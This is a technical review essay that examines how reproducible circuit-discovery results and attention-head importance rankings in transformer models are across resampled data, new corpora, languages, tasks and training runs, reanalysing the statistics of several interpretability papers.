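The researchers tested GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version. For the bootstrap test, they made 100 datasets by sampling the original with replacement, found a circuit on each, and averaged the Jaccard index over pairs of circuits. They repeated this with new datasets from a generator and with paraphrased prompts. They also measured circuit error, the share of examples on which the circuit alone and the full model make different predictions.

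The mean Jaccard index was 0.561 under the bootstrap, 0.790 with new datasets and 0.799 with paraphrases. The corresponding circuit errors were 0.44, 0.30 and 0.15. The averages hide large differences between tasks and models:

| Task | Model | Jaccard, bootstrap | Jaccard, new datasets | Error, bootstrap | Error, new datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
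| Greater-than | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Name completion | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| Name completion | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| Name completion | GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Agreement | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Agreement | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Agreement | GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.06 |

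GPT-2 small had more stable circuits with lower error than the Llama models, and instruction tuning made no consistent difference. Méloux and colleagues suggest that results from small test models may make circuit discovery look more reliable than it is in larger ones. That may be right, but GPT-2's agreement circuit consists of a single connection, so its perfect index is not very impressive. Several of the Llama circuits also disagree with the full model on most examples, so their instability is weaker evidence about the model's mechanism.

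A mean index can also average over very different pairs. For name completion in Llama-3.2-1B, the bootstrap indices average 0.39 with a standard deviation of about 0.33, so some pairs of circuits are nearly identical and others share almost nothing. In GPT-2, the indices form several clusters. The method may be finding a few distinct, fairly stable circuits rather than gradual variations on one.

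### Do circuits survive rewording better than resampling?

Méloux and colleagues conclude from the averages that EAP-IG is highly sensitive to the particular sample, and that new datasets and paraphrases give more consistent circuits than resampling does. This would be odd, because a new dataset is also a new sample. Its examples are all different, so it should have at least as much sampling noise as a bootstrap dataset of the same size.

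These averages cover different experiments. The paraphrase test left out subject–verb agreement because the researchers couldn't easily reword those sentences, which came from a grammar. On the five combinations of task and model that all three tests share, the bootstrap does even worse, with a mean of 0.43 compared with 0.75 for new datasets and 0.80 for paraphrases. The small advantage of paraphrases over new datasets comes entirely from the greater-than task in the instruction-tuned Llama, where the index is 0.85 for paraphrases and 0.51 for new datasets. Without that combination, new datasets have a slightly higher mean than paraphrases.

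Repeated examples give no reason to expect a gap as large as 0.43 for the bootstrap against 0.75. A bootstrap dataset leaves out about 37% of the original examples and repeats others, so it has fewer distinct examples than a new dataset of the same size. But two bootstrap datasets also share many examples, because both come from the same original. For a simple average, these two effects cancel, so two bootstrap averages differ by about as much as two averages from fresh samples. This is why the bootstrap works as a measure of sampling error. Repetition could still matter for a procedure that searches for a path after averaging.

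A likelier explanation, at least for name completion, is that the tests used different data. The bootstrap resampled an existing dataset, while the new datasets came from a generator that other researchers had written. The circuit for the instruction-tuned Llama had an error of 0.69 on the original name-completion data without resampling, the same as the bootstrap average, so the high error comes from the original dataset and not from the bootstrap. The error was 0.22 on the new datasets and 0.18 on the paraphrases. The paraphrase results are so close to those from the generator that the paraphrases may have started from generated prompts.

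Subject–verb agreement offers a partial check, because its data seem to come from a generator in both tests. On this task, the gap between bootstrap and new datasets is 0.14 and 0.08 for the two Llama models, smaller than the 0.18 to 0.47 on the other tasks.

The greater-than results fit less well. Error is about the same in both tests, yet the Jaccard index rises from 0.42 to 0.74 in one model and from 0.33 to 0.51 in the other. Larger or more uniform generated datasets would produce this pattern. The mix of examples could also contribute, since a model may use different circuits for different templates, and a bootstrap sample changes how often each template appears.

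Paraphrasing also seems to remove some of the sampling noise. If a reworded prompt keeps the same names or years, only part of the input has changed, so we can't conclude from these results that wording matters less than the choice of examples. A fairer test would bootstrap the generated datasets, compare them with new ones of equal size, and paraphrase those same examples.

### Settings that change the circuit on fixed data

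Circuits can vary with the method as well as the sample. Méloux and colleagues also held the data fixed and ran seven versions of the method on the instruction-tuned Llama. The versions differed in the scoring formula, the way scores were combined across examples, or the intervention. They compared each circuit with the median of the seven. The Jaccard index ranged from 0.09 to 1 for greater-than, from 0.07 to 1 for name completion and from 0.53 to 1 for agreement.

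For greater-than, the published median circuit has 28 connections and comes from replacing activations with their mean. Patching in activations from the altered input gives a circuit of 16 connections, all among those 28. Patching with the median score across examples instead of the sum gives a circuit of 10 connections, only 3 of which are among the 28. All three circuits have an error of 0.19 or 0.20, so predictive performance gives no reason to prefer one.

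A low Jaccard index can also exaggerate the disagreement between circuits of different sizes. For name completion in the base Llama model, one version of the method found a circuit with 7 connections and another found one with 448. The larger circuit contains all 7, but the Jaccard index is 0.016.

In GPT-2 small, the researchers also replaced the usual intervention with random noise in the token embeddings, the vectors that represent the input words. More noise generally made the circuits less stable and less accurate. Above an amplitude of 0.5, however, the circuits became more stable but still performed poorly, so high agreement between samples doesn't show that they are accurate.

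### Fresh questions for retrieval heads

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested head rankings more directly in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*. They looked for heads that attend from a question to the passages in a long text that answer it. Their attention-pattern score has the same form as Kadir and Sonntag's. It adds up the attention from each question token to the relevant passages, then averages over these tokens and over the examples.

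Zhang and colleagues drew three non-overlapping random sets of 128 questions from Natural Questions, a dataset of real search queries. They ranked the heads on each set and compared the top 64. In Llama-3.1-8B, the three pairs of rankings shared 51, 51 and 53 of these heads. In Qwen2.5-7B, they shared 50, 53 and 57. Two unrelated rankings would share about 4 or 5.

About a fifth of the list, 13 of 64 heads, therefore changes with the sample. By the formula for replaced heads, this would mean that about 23 heads have scores in a band one standard error wide around the cut-off. Using 512 questions instead of 128 should then reduce the number of heads replaced to 6 or 7. This extrapolation is rough because it assumes that every head's score is equally noisy and that scores are evenly spread near rank 64.

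The changes barely affected how useful the heads were. Zhang and colleagues used the selected heads' attention to reorder search results, and scored the quality of the new order from 0 to 100. Across the three sets, the score ranged from 49.7 to 49.9 for Llama and from 44.2 to 44.5 for Qwen. However, their search system uses only 16 heads in models of this size, so the heads that move in or out near rank 64 wouldn't normally affect it. The result is good evidence that 128 questions are enough to build the system, but weaker evidence that it doesn't matter which heads are in the top 64.

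### Why do the head rankings look steadier?

The results for circuit connections and retrieval heads are below, on a single scale. The figures in brackets leave out subject–verb agreement, which the paraphrase test didn't cover.

| Items compared | What changed | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit connections | Bootstrap sample | 0.56 (0.43) |
| Circuit connections | New datasets | 0.79 (0.75) |
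| Circuit connections | Paraphrased prompts | (0.80) |
| Top 64 heads, Llama-3.1-8B | New questions | 0.66, 0.66, 0.71 |
| Top 64 heads, Qwen2.5-7B | New questions | 0.64, 0.71, 0.80 |

The retrieval heads average about 0.70, well above the bootstrap figure for circuits but below the figure for new datasets. The new-dataset figure is the closer comparison for three separate sets of questions. Only one of the six comparisons reaches the threshold of 0.8 that Méloux and colleagues propose for a stable circuit. Some other attention scores are even more stable. In Kadir and Sonntag's work, halves of the visual-head data share 96 to 99 of the top 100 heads.

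The studies also differ in the type of score, the selection procedure, the size of the sets and the data, so this pattern can't be attributed only to heads being more stable than connections. The type of score seems to matter, and *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery* isolates its effect by measuring a descriptive and a causal score on the same heads and texts. The descriptive score is the similarity between a head's output and the value vector that the head computes at the same position. The causal score is the change in the model's loss after removing the part of the output that points in the direction of that vector, which is a smaller intervention than ablating the whole head.

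Each half of the data contained 64 documents of 128 tokens. The descriptive measure had a split-half Spearman correlation above 0.99 in all three models. The causal effect reached only 0.80 in GPT-2, 0.53 in Pythia-410M and 0.42 in Pythia-160M. The Spearman–Brown formula extends to a sample $c$ times as large:

$$r_c = \frac{c\,r}{1 + (c-1)\,r}$$

Applied loosely to these rank correlations, it implies that the causal ranking in Pythia-160M would need about 140 times as much text to reach a correlation of 0.99.

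We have good reason to expect this difference. Attention weights lie between 0 and 1, so they can't cancel across examples, whereas causal effects can be positive or negative. An attention score can also average over every token of a question, while many causal measures yield only one number per example, such as the change in preference between two names. Finally, a causal effect passes through all the later layers, where its size depends on what else is in the input.

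Scoring connections rather than heads probably adds to the noise. A head sends its output to many later components, so its influence is split across many connection scores. If the noise in those scores is partly independent, it averages out in the head's total effect but not in the score of any one connection. There are also far more connections than heads near the cut-off, and because the selected connections must form complete paths, one small change can cause several others.

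The top of a causal ranking of whole heads can still be fairly reproducible. *Characterize Then Distill* (Saha Roy, 2026) studied Qwen3-14B as it assigned diagnosis codes to hospital discharge summaries. For each of the model's 1,600 heads, it estimated how much removing the head would weaken the model's preference for the code it wrote. Across 200 random splits of the patients into halves, the top eight heads from one half had 83% to 100% of the importance of the other half's top eight.

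This measure is less strict than a Jaccard index, because replacing a head with a nearly equal one barely lowers the score. It is a better guide to whether the selected heads account for most of the effect, but a poor guide to whether any particular head belongs on the list. Saha Roy did not rely on separate rankings for individual summaries, because each summary contained too few decisions to identify the heads important to it.

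A ranking of heads can also hold on a new sample of text and still not predict which heads affect the loss. In Pythia-410M, the descriptive measure in *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery* was almost perfectly reproducible, but its correlation with the intervention's causal effect on the loss was −0.03. The causal effect had a split-half correlation of 0.53, so noise couldn't have hidden a strong relationship.

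## Does the ranking hold on another corpus for the same task?

Michel and colleagues ran the first direct test in 2019. They removed each head of their English-to-French translation model in turn and scored the translations on newstest2013, a set of news articles, and on MTNT, a set of noisy, informal text. They did the same with a BERT model fine-tuned on MNLI, using the matched validation set, which covers the same genres as the training data, and the mismatched set, which covers different ones. In both tests, the task and the model's weights stayed the same while the text changed.

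For both models, the correlation between the effects of removing each head on one test set and on the other was above 0.5. The heads with the largest effects on one set also tended to have the same effect on the other. The paper takes this as a sign that the most important heads are "universally" important, but the correlation can't support a claim that strong.

### What a correlation above 0.5 can hide

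Only 8 of the 96 heads in the translation model's encoder had a significant effect on newstest2013. Removing four of those improved the score, and removing any of the other four lowered it by 0.31 to 0.53 BLEU. These last four heads account for about 57% of the variance in the 96 published effects.

If the four heads had exactly the same effects on MTNT and the effects of the other 92 were in random order, the Pearson correlation between the two sets of effects would still be about 0.59 on average, while Spearman's coefficient would be about 0.12. Four stable heads are therefore enough to produce a Pearson correlation above 0.5. This calculation doesn't reconstruct the MTNT result, since the published correlation may also cover heads outside the encoder.

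Noise, on the other hand, could lower the correlation even if every head had the same true effect on both corpora. The effects of the other 92 heads have a standard deviation of only 0.07 BLEU. The smallest significant change was 0.15 and the largest non-significant one was 0.19, so the sampling error of a single effect is probably between 0.06 and 0.08. Much of the order among these heads could therefore be noise.

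A correlation of 0.5 between the two corpora could mean that a few heads matter on both and the rest have unrelated effects on each, or that the whole ranking is stable but poorly measured. In either case, it wouldn't show whether the ranking holds on other tasks.

### How precisely does MNLI measure one head?

Each MNLI validation set has about 10,000 examples. Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky (2020), in *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*, list 20,000 for the two together. Suppose that removing a head turns $b$ correct answers into wrong ones and $c$ wrong answers into correct ones. The change in accuracy is $(c-b)/n$, and its standard error is

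$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} \approx \frac{\sqrt{b+c}}{n}$$

The standard error is 0.14 percentage points if the removal affects 200 of the 10,000 answers in this way, and 0.22 points if it affects 500.

Most single-head effects are probably not much larger than this. When Michel and colleagues kept only the best head in a layer, BERT's accuracy changed by anywhere from a gain of 0.10 points to a loss of 0.96, depending on the layer. Removing a single head would usually change accuracy less.

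If the true effects have a standard deviation of 0.2 points across heads and the sampling error is 0.14 points, the reliability is about 0.67. The measured effects on the two validation sets would then have a correlation of only about 0.67, even if the true effects were identical. An observed correlation of 0.5 would correspond to about 0.75 after correction for noise.

The observed correlation also limits how much of the measured effects can be noise. The two sets contain different examples, so their sampling errors should be independent. If they are, a correlation of 0.5 requires at least half of the variance in the measured MNLI effects to be real, although most of that real variance could still come from a few heads.

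The paper's significance tests are little help in judging individual heads. Michel and colleagues used a t-test for BERT. If they treated the results with and without a head as separate samples, a change would need to exceed about 1.3 points to be significant at the 1% level, given BERT's typical accuracy of around 84% on this task. That would explain why even the loss of 0.96 points wasn't significant. A paired test, which compares the two results on each question, could detect much smaller effects.

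Another of their checks is more encouraging, though it uses a new sample from the same genres rather than a new corpus. They chose the best single head in each BERT layer twice, once on the matched validation set and once on 5,000 training examples. In 9 of the 12 layers, the two choices gave the same validation accuracy to two decimal places, so they were probably the same head. Random choices would agree in about one layer.

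### Changing the language but not the weights

Another language is a bigger change than another genre. Held and Yang (2023), in *Shapley Head Pruning*, fine-tuned XLM-R, a multilingual model with 144 heads, on English inference data. They then scored the same model's heads in 15 languages, using 512 examples that had the same content in every language. Their score is the Shapley value, a way of dividing credit among the members of a team:

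$$\phi_h = \underset{A}{\mathrm{mean}}\ \big[V(A \cup \{h\}) - V(A)\big]$$

Here $A$ is a set of other heads switched on, and $V(A)$ is the model's accuracy with that set minus its accuracy with no heads. The score averages the gain from adding head $h$ over many randomly chosen sets. A head with a backup can therefore still get credit, because the backup is missing from some sets. Held and Yang used only sets with at least half of the heads, so the score mostly describes a nearly intact model.

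The rankings correlated strongly between all the languages except Swahili. Four heads were in the top 20 for every language, whereas 15 unrelated rankings would almost never share even one. The clearest exception was the fifth head in layer six, which improved accuracy in Swahili and reduced it in the other 14 languages.

Swahili had the least pretraining data of the 15 languages, and the model was least accurate on it, at 63%. Its different ranking could reflect a real difference in how the model processes Swahili, or noisier scores. A split-half ceiling for each language would help separate the two. The correlations between the other languages may also be slightly too high, because the languages share the same 512 examples.

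The results vary more for part-of-speech tagging, which labels words as nouns, verbs and so on. Held and Yang fine-tuned XLM-R on English tagging data and used different sentences in each language. They found no harmful heads in English but 18 in Chinese. Both the language and the content changed, so either could explain the difference.

Newer language models also have heads that rank highly across languages. Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Focusing on Language*, scored the heads of three models on Wikipedia text, again without changing the weights. They used a gradient-based score that counts only the inputs on which strengthening the head would reduce the loss. In Aya-23-8B, about 10 of the 1,024 heads were in the top 4% (about 41 heads) for every one of ten languages. In Llama-3.2-3B, about 5% of all heads were in the top 19% for every language.

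Roughly a quarter of each list was common to all the languages. Any two languages may have shared far more, since overlap across all the lists is a much stricter requirement than overlap between two. When Liu and colleagues switched off the common heads, the average summarisation score fell from 78.5 to 66.2 in Aya and from 66.3 to 49.6 in Llama. Switching off the same number of random heads changed the score by less than one point in both models. However, the high-ranking heads were mostly in the lower layers, so random heads from the same layers would have been a fairer comparison.

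The same models have heads that matter more for particular languages. Liu and colleagues took the top 2% of heads for each language and excluded the common heads. For almost every language, removing the remaining heads damaged the model's predictions in that language more than in any other. Wikipedia articles differ in subject as well as language, so some of these heads may respond to the content.

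Two further papers describe a similar mixture of shared and specialised heads. *A Closer Look at Transformer Attention for Multilingual Translation* (2023) found that different language pairs tended to use the same heads for the same functions, such as reordering words. *Do Multilingual LLMs have specialized language heads?* (2026) found some heads that contributed only in English, some only in Hindi and some in both. It used 500 aligned examples and acknowledges that heads with no visible effect may respond to patterns missing from those examples.

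### Changing the language and the weights

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Contributions of Transformer Attention Heads in Multi- and Cross-lingual Tasks*, give the most complete set of correlations between languages, but they fine-tuned a separate model for each language. They started from two pretrained multilingual models, mBERT and XLM-R, fine-tuned for three epochs (passes through the training data), then calculated gradient-based scores on separate development data.

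They did this for part-of-speech tagging, named entity recognition (finding the names of people, places and organisations) and slot filling (picking out details such as the destination in a travel request). Each task covered nine languages, which gives 36 pairs of languages. The table shows the Spearman coefficients, with means calculated from the published values.

| Task | mBERT, mean (range) | XLM-R, mean (range) |
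|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging | 0.77 (0.67–0.87) | 0.96 (0.94–0.97) |
| Named entities | 0.72 (0.38–0.87) | 0.93 (0.86–0.97) |
| Slot filling | 0.78 (0.62–0.89) | 0.95 (0.90–0.98) |

The pretrained model made a bigger difference than the task. In mBERT, the lowest correlations for named entities all involve Urdu, which averages 0.53 with the other languages. Urdu's training set had almost 290,000 examples, about 14 times as many as the next largest, so three epochs may have moved the weights much further from their starting point. The size of the training set can't be the whole explanation, because the same Urdu data gave an average correlation of 0.93 in XLM-R.

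Ma and colleagues conclude that the important heads are almost the same in every language. The XLM-R results support this for their gradient-based score, but a score can be consistent across languages and still be a poor guide to which heads a model needs. In mBERT, they compared removing the highest-ranked heads with removing random ones, removing up to 12 heads and keeping the best result from each series. Removing the top heads gave a worse result in 15 of 32 comparisons, a better one in 15 and an equal one in 2. Keeping only the best result can hide the most damaging removals, but the comparison still gives little reason to think that the ranking identifies the most important heads.

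### How much changes without new data?

If each dataset has its own trained model, a difference between two rankings could come from the data or from the weights. Michel and colleagues isolated the effect of the data by comparing $R(w, A)$ with $R(w, B)$, where $R(w, D)$ is the ranking that a model with weights $w$ gives on dataset $D$. Ma and colleagues compared $R(w_A, A)$ with $R(w_B, B)$, where $w_A$ and $w_B$ are weights from training on A and B. They did not train a second model on A with a different random seed as a control.

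This problem affects low correlations much more than high ones. XLM-R's rankings agreed closely even though both the weights and the language had changed, so probably neither had a large effect on the score. mBERT's lower correlations are harder to interpret, because two models fine-tuned on the same language might not have agreed any better.

Prasanna and colleagues show that fine-tuning can produce unstable results. They fine-tuned BERT five times on each of nine language tasks, using the same pretrained weights and data but different random starting values for the small classifier on top. They then removed the lowest-scoring heads in rounds, along with other parts of the network, for as long as the model kept at least 90% of its original performance.

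They used Fleiss' kappa to measure how consistently the same heads survived across the five runs. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and it was only 0.15 to 0.32, depending on the task. Most heads had similarly low scores, so many could be removed with about equal success. A small difference in an early round can also affect every later round. This makes a set of survivors less stable than a ranking of heads in the complete model, and may explain why agreement was so much lower than in XLM-R. Held and Yang cite this instability as a reason to keep the weights fixed.

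Fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model inherit its heads, so the fifth head in layer six can be compared across copies. A head's number has no shared meaning across models trained from scratch with different random starting weights, because swapping two heads within a layer, together with their weights, leaves a model's output unchanged.

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, dealt with this by matching heads according to where they attend. They trained 26 configurations of small GPT-style models, with 50 copies of most and 5 copies of each GPT-2 small version. The copies of a configuration had the same training data but different random seeds. For a head $h$ in copy $m$, the stability score is

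$$S_h = \underset{n \ne m}{\mathrm{mean}}\ \max_j\ \underset{p}{\mathrm{mean}}\ \cos\big(A_h^{(m)}(p),\ A_j^{(n)}(p)\big)$$

$A_h^{(m)}(p)$ is the head's table of attention weights on prompt $p$. The formula compares this table with that of every head $j$ in the same layer of another copy $n$, averages the similarity for each $j$ over 100 prompts, and keeps the highest average. It then averages these highest values over all the other copies. A score of 1 means that every copy has a head with the same attention pattern.

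In a model with eight layers of eight heads, the average similarity score fell from about 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth. Even 0.70 overstates the similarity, because attention weights are never negative, so unrelated heads still have some similarity, and taking the best of eight matches raises the score further. Letting heads match across layers increased the scores only slightly. Longer prompts lowered them sharply, so the measured stability also depended on the text.

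Bali and colleagues also removed each head and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. In later layers, removing the less stable heads, which were harder to match, tended to hurt prediction more, so these heads weren't simply unimportant. However, the correlations within layers were small and noisy.

The optimiser also affected stability. In the deeper models, AdamW, which gradually shrinks the weights during training, made heads more stable than standard Adam, with almost no change in predictive performance. These results concern attention patterns and don't include a correlation between importance rankings, but they show that retraining can change which heads a model learns, even when the data and architecture stay the same.

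### Different heads for different tables?

In *Importance Scoring of Transformer Attention Heads in Learning Tabular Data*, JadAllah, Akhter and colleagues (2026) make the strongest recent claim that head importance depends on the dataset. They trained TransTab, a transformer for tabular data, separately on 40 datasets of 500 to 96,320 rows. Each model had six layers of eight heads. They conclude that head importance varies considerably from one tabular dataset to another, in contrast to language and vision.

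The scores do seem to identify useful heads within a dataset. The researchers removed 10, 20, 30 and 40 heads from the model for each dataset, which gave 160 comparisons between removal strategies. Removing the lowest-scoring heads first preserved performance best in 116 of them.

The evidence for differences between datasets is much weaker and comes mainly from maps of the scores for three datasets: handwritten digits, eye movements and software faults. The paper gives no rank correlation between them. The weights differ in all three cases, and so does the training procedure. For the digits and software datasets, but not the eye-movement dataset, the researchers adjusted each head's strength during training according to its importance score, which can itself change how importance is distributed.

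Head numbers may not correspond between these models either. One map shows high scores for head 4 in the lower layers, but a similar head could have a different number after another training run on the same table. The paper's finding that no layer is consistently the most important avoids this problem, because reordering the heads within a layer doesn't change the layer's total. That finding would still need a comparison with models retrained on the same table.

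TransTab would allow a cleaner test. It represents column names as text and is designed to transfer between tables with different columns, so researchers could train one model on several tables, freeze its weights and rank the same 48 heads on each table.

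## Does the ranking hold on another task?

A new task changes what the model has to do with its input, so we should expect some heads to move in the ranking even if each keeps the same function. Published results range from rank correlations of 0.92 between tasks to almost no overlap among the strongest heads. Much of that range arises because researchers define importance differently.

### Similar tasks in BERT

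BERT needs fine-tuning for each task, so Hao and colleagues trained a separate copy on each of four datasets. Two of them, MNLI and RTE, test inference. In MRPC, the model judges whether two sentences mean the same thing, and in SST-2, whether a sentence is positive or negative. The researchers scored all 144 heads with their attribution method, using 200 held-out examples, then calculated the Pearson correlation between the scores for different datasets.

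The scores for MNLI, RTE and MRPC were strongly correlated, while the important heads on SST-2 differed from those on RTE and MRPC. Hao and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning uses the same subset of heads for similar tasks.

Input format could also explain this pattern. MNLI, RTE and MRPC use pairs of sentences, while SST-2 uses single sentences. The paper's analysis of which words interact suggests that the format matters. On MNLI, the connections that contribute most are fairly short in the first two layers and again in layers 6 to 8, then become longer in the top three, as the model matches one sentence with the other. On SST-2, they lengthen steadily from layer to layer. A sentiment dataset made of sentence pairs would help separate the effect of the task from that of the format. Each dataset also had its own fine-tuned weights, which could have changed the ranking.

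### Fourteen tasks with the same weights

Larger language models can perform many tasks from a prompt alone, so researchers can change the task without changing the weights. Bansal and colleagues did this with OPT-66B, which has 4,608 attention heads, 72 in each of its 64 layers. Their 14 tasks included science questions, common-sense reasoning and eight tasks from SuperGLUE, a benchmark of language understanding. They scored each head's importance with the gradient-based method of Michel and colleagues, measuring the loss only on the words of the correct answer. They ranked the heads three times for each task, with zero, one and five solved examples in the prompt.

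The Spearman coefficients were positive and significant at the 1% level for all 91 pairs of tasks, whatever the number of examples. With 4,608 heads, however, a coefficient of 0.04 is enough to be significant at that level.

The ranking of heads on ReCoRD, a reading-comprehension task with long passages, tended to agree least with the rankings on the other tasks. Without examples in the prompt, its coefficient was 0.13 with both COPA, which asks for the likelier cause or effect of an event, and Winogrande, which asks what a pronoun refers to. Its coefficient with OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, was the lowest, so it was at most 0.13. ReCoRD differs from these tasks in both the length of its text and the kind of reasoning it needs, and the comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

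Bansal and colleagues also ranked the heads by their average score over the 14 tasks. Every task's own ranking correlated positively with this pooled ranking, partly because the average includes that task's scores. A plain average also gives more influence to tasks with larger scores.

### The same task with more examples in the prompt

Bansal and colleagues don't report a split-half ceiling for these coefficients. The closest substitute is their comparison of head rankings on the same task with different numbers of solved examples in the prompt. The table gives the mean Spearman coefficients over the 14 tasks.

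| Examples in the prompt | Mean Spearman |
|---|---|
| None and one | 0.39 |
| None and five | 0.37 |
| One and five | 0.41 |

The 14 tasks gave similar results, with a variance of only 0.001 (a standard deviation of about 0.03). The paper takes the 0.41 as a sign that prompts with examples share more of their important heads with each other than with prompts that have no examples. This is weak evidence, because the three means differ by only about as much as the results vary across tasks.

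The more striking result is that all three coefficients are low. Adding one solved example seems to change much of the ranking, even though the task and the weights stay the same. Some of the change could be noise. The software also chose the examples at random, so prompts with one and five examples differed in which examples they contained as well as how many.

These figures help bound the effect of noise. If noise caused all the disagreement within a task, the reliability of each ranking would be about 0.4, and correcting for this noise would raise the correlation between ReCoRD's and COPA's rankings from 0.13 to about 0.33. If there were no noise, the correlation would stay at 0.13. In either case, ReCoRD's ranking agrees with COPA's much less than a typical task's ranking agrees with itself under a different prompt.

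### Using one task's ranking to prune another

Pruning shows whether the disagreements between rankings affect performance. Bansal and colleagues removed the lowest-ranked heads first, 10% at a time, and measured accuracy after each step. When they used each task's own ranking, average accuracy changed little until about 70% of the heads had been removed. On two of the SuperGLUE tasks, WSC and CB, accuracy without examples in the prompt was higher with those heads removed than with the full model.

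They then pruned the model for COPA, Winogrande and ReCoRD with four rankings: the task's own, the pooled one, and those of the tasks whose rankings correlated most and least with its own. Without examples in the prompt, removing up to 50% of the heads barely changed accuracy with any of the four rankings. By 70%, pruning with ReCoRD's ranking had caused a sharp fall in accuracy on COPA and Winogrande. The fall was less sharp with one example in the prompt and disappeared with five.

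The paper suggests that as the prompt gains more examples, the model comes to rely on the same heads across tasks. The examples may instead give the model more ways to reach the answer, so it can tolerate losing useful heads. The results up to 50% pruning are also hard to attribute to the rankings without knowing how much harm random pruning would do.

At the 70% mark, ReCoRD's accuracy was higher with the pooled ranking than with its own, so a dataset's own ranking is not always the best one for pruning, even on that dataset. Pooling averages out some of the noise in each task's scores, which may explain the result. The gradient-based score also treats each head separately, so it may not predict the effect of removing more than 3,000 together.

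Bansal and colleagues also tested the pooled ranking on two tasks they hadn't used to make it. On MathQA, a set of mathematical word problems, accuracy stayed within one or two percentage points of that achieved with MathQA's own ranking. On LAMBADA, where the model predicts the last word of a passage, the pooled ranking did noticeably worse.

The paper concludes that the ranking generalises well to MathQA and less well to LAMBADA, but the two tasks aren't equally sensitive to removing heads. MathQA is multiple choice, so a model that mostly guesses keeps some of its accuracy whichever heads it loses. LAMBADA asks for the last word of a passage, which a guess almost never gets right. The small gap on MathQA is therefore good evidence of transfer only if the model scores well above chance.

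Bansal and colleagues also looked for heads that might be useful in any task. They focused on induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. They generated 100 random sequences of tokens, repeated each one four times, and measured how much each head attended to the token that had followed the current one in earlier repeats. Since the sequences had no meaning, this score didn't depend on any of the 14 tasks.

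Only a small number of heads had high matching scores, and most of them were above layer 30. When heads were pruned by the pooled ranking, the model kept much of its total matching score until about 40% of them were gone, so the lowest-ranked heads contributed little to it. This suggests that induction heads are among the important heads the tasks share. Some tasks seem to rely on induction heads more than others, since the total matching score fell more slowly at first under the rankings for ReCoRD and HellaSwag, a task about how everyday situations continue, than under the ranking for OpenBookQA.

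### A low correlation beside a high overlap

The sharp fall on COPA and Winogrande seems to fit their low correlation with ReCoRD. But ReCoRD shares 71% of its top 30% of heads with COPA, as mentioned earlier, and 76% with Winogrande. Bansal and colleagues conclude that the important heads are largely the same even though the rankings differ. The low correlations are still hard to reconcile with the large overlaps.

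Let $p$ be the fraction of heads in the top group and $q$ the fraction of that group that two rankings share. If the order is otherwise random within the top and bottom groups, then

$$\rho \approx 3p\,(q - p)$$

This follows because the average ranks of the two groups differ by half the length of the list for any $p$. If ranks are expressed as fractions of the list, their covariance is $\tfrac14\,p(q-p)$, and dividing by their variance, $\tfrac1{12}$, gives the formula. With $p = 0.3$, an overlap of 71% gives the earlier figure of 0.37, and an overlap of 76% gives 0.41. Both are about three times the reported 0.13.

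Noise can't explain the gap, because it would make the order within the groups more random, and a random order gives coefficients of 0.37 and 0.41. For the coefficient to fall to 0.13, the order within the groups has to be partly reversed.

The shared top heads can't account for much of this. Fully reversing their order would lower the coefficient by only 0.02, because they all lie within the first 30% of both lists. About 61% of heads are in the bottom group for both ReCoRD and COPA. If the reversal were confined to these heads, their two rankings would need a correlation of about −0.8, or about −0.9 for Winogrande. It is hard to see why two tasks would rank their least important heads in nearly opposite orders.

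The heads that change groups could also produce the low coefficient. The top 30% contains 1,382 heads, so an overlap of 71% means ReCoRD and COPA each have about 400 top heads that the other lacks. If the order were random within the groups, these heads would on average be 15% of the way down one ranking and 65% of the way down the other. To produce a coefficient of 0.13, they would need to be about 9% and 81% of the way down. For Winogrande, the positions would be about 7% and 87%.

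That would mean the tasks share most of their top heads, but each also depends heavily on a few hundred heads that the other barely uses. The pruning results count against this. About 400 heads would be near the top for COPA and near the bottom for ReCoRD, so pruning by ReCoRD's ranking would have removed most of them by the 50% mark. Yet COPA's accuracy had hardly changed at that point. Either those heads matter less than their scores suggest, or the figures have another explanation, such as a misprint or a difference between the scores used for the correlation and those used for the overlap.

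### A shared core for images, documents and video

A more recent study, *Mechanistic Insights into Functional Sparsity in Multimodal LLMs via CoRe Heads* (Sun, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), found much closer agreement. It ranked the heads of Qwen3-VL-4B, a model that takes images and text, on four datasets, with questions about objects in photographs (RefCOCOg), events in videos (VidSTG), figures and pages in documents (MMDocIR), and evidence spread over many pages (MMLongBench).

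The researchers adapted Zhang and colleagues' attention-pattern score, which measures attention from a question to the passages that answer it. In their version, the annotated target was a box around an object in RefCOCOg, a set of frames in VidSTG, and a page or figure in the document datasets.

Spearman coefficients between the head rankings on the four datasets ranged from 0.79 to 0.92, with the highest between MMLongBench and VidSTG. The model has 1,152 heads, so the top 5% on each dataset contains about 58. About 30 heads, roughly half of each list, were in the top 5% on all four datasets, whereas four unrelated rankings would almost never have even one top head in common.

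This is strong evidence that the ranking is stable for one function, but Sun and colleagues varied the visual material much more than the operation they measured. In each task, the score measures whether a head attends from a question to the relevant part of the input. A head that tracked motion in videos without attending to the annotated frames would score low on VidSTG, however useful it was.

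The researchers entered zero where a head's score was missing, which may have raised the correlations. If the same heads were missing on two datasets, they would all be at the bottom of both rankings. By the formula from the previous section, two otherwise unrelated rankings would have a coefficient of about 0.27 if 10% of heads were missing from both. The correlations would not have this problem if few heads were missing, or if different heads were missing on each dataset.

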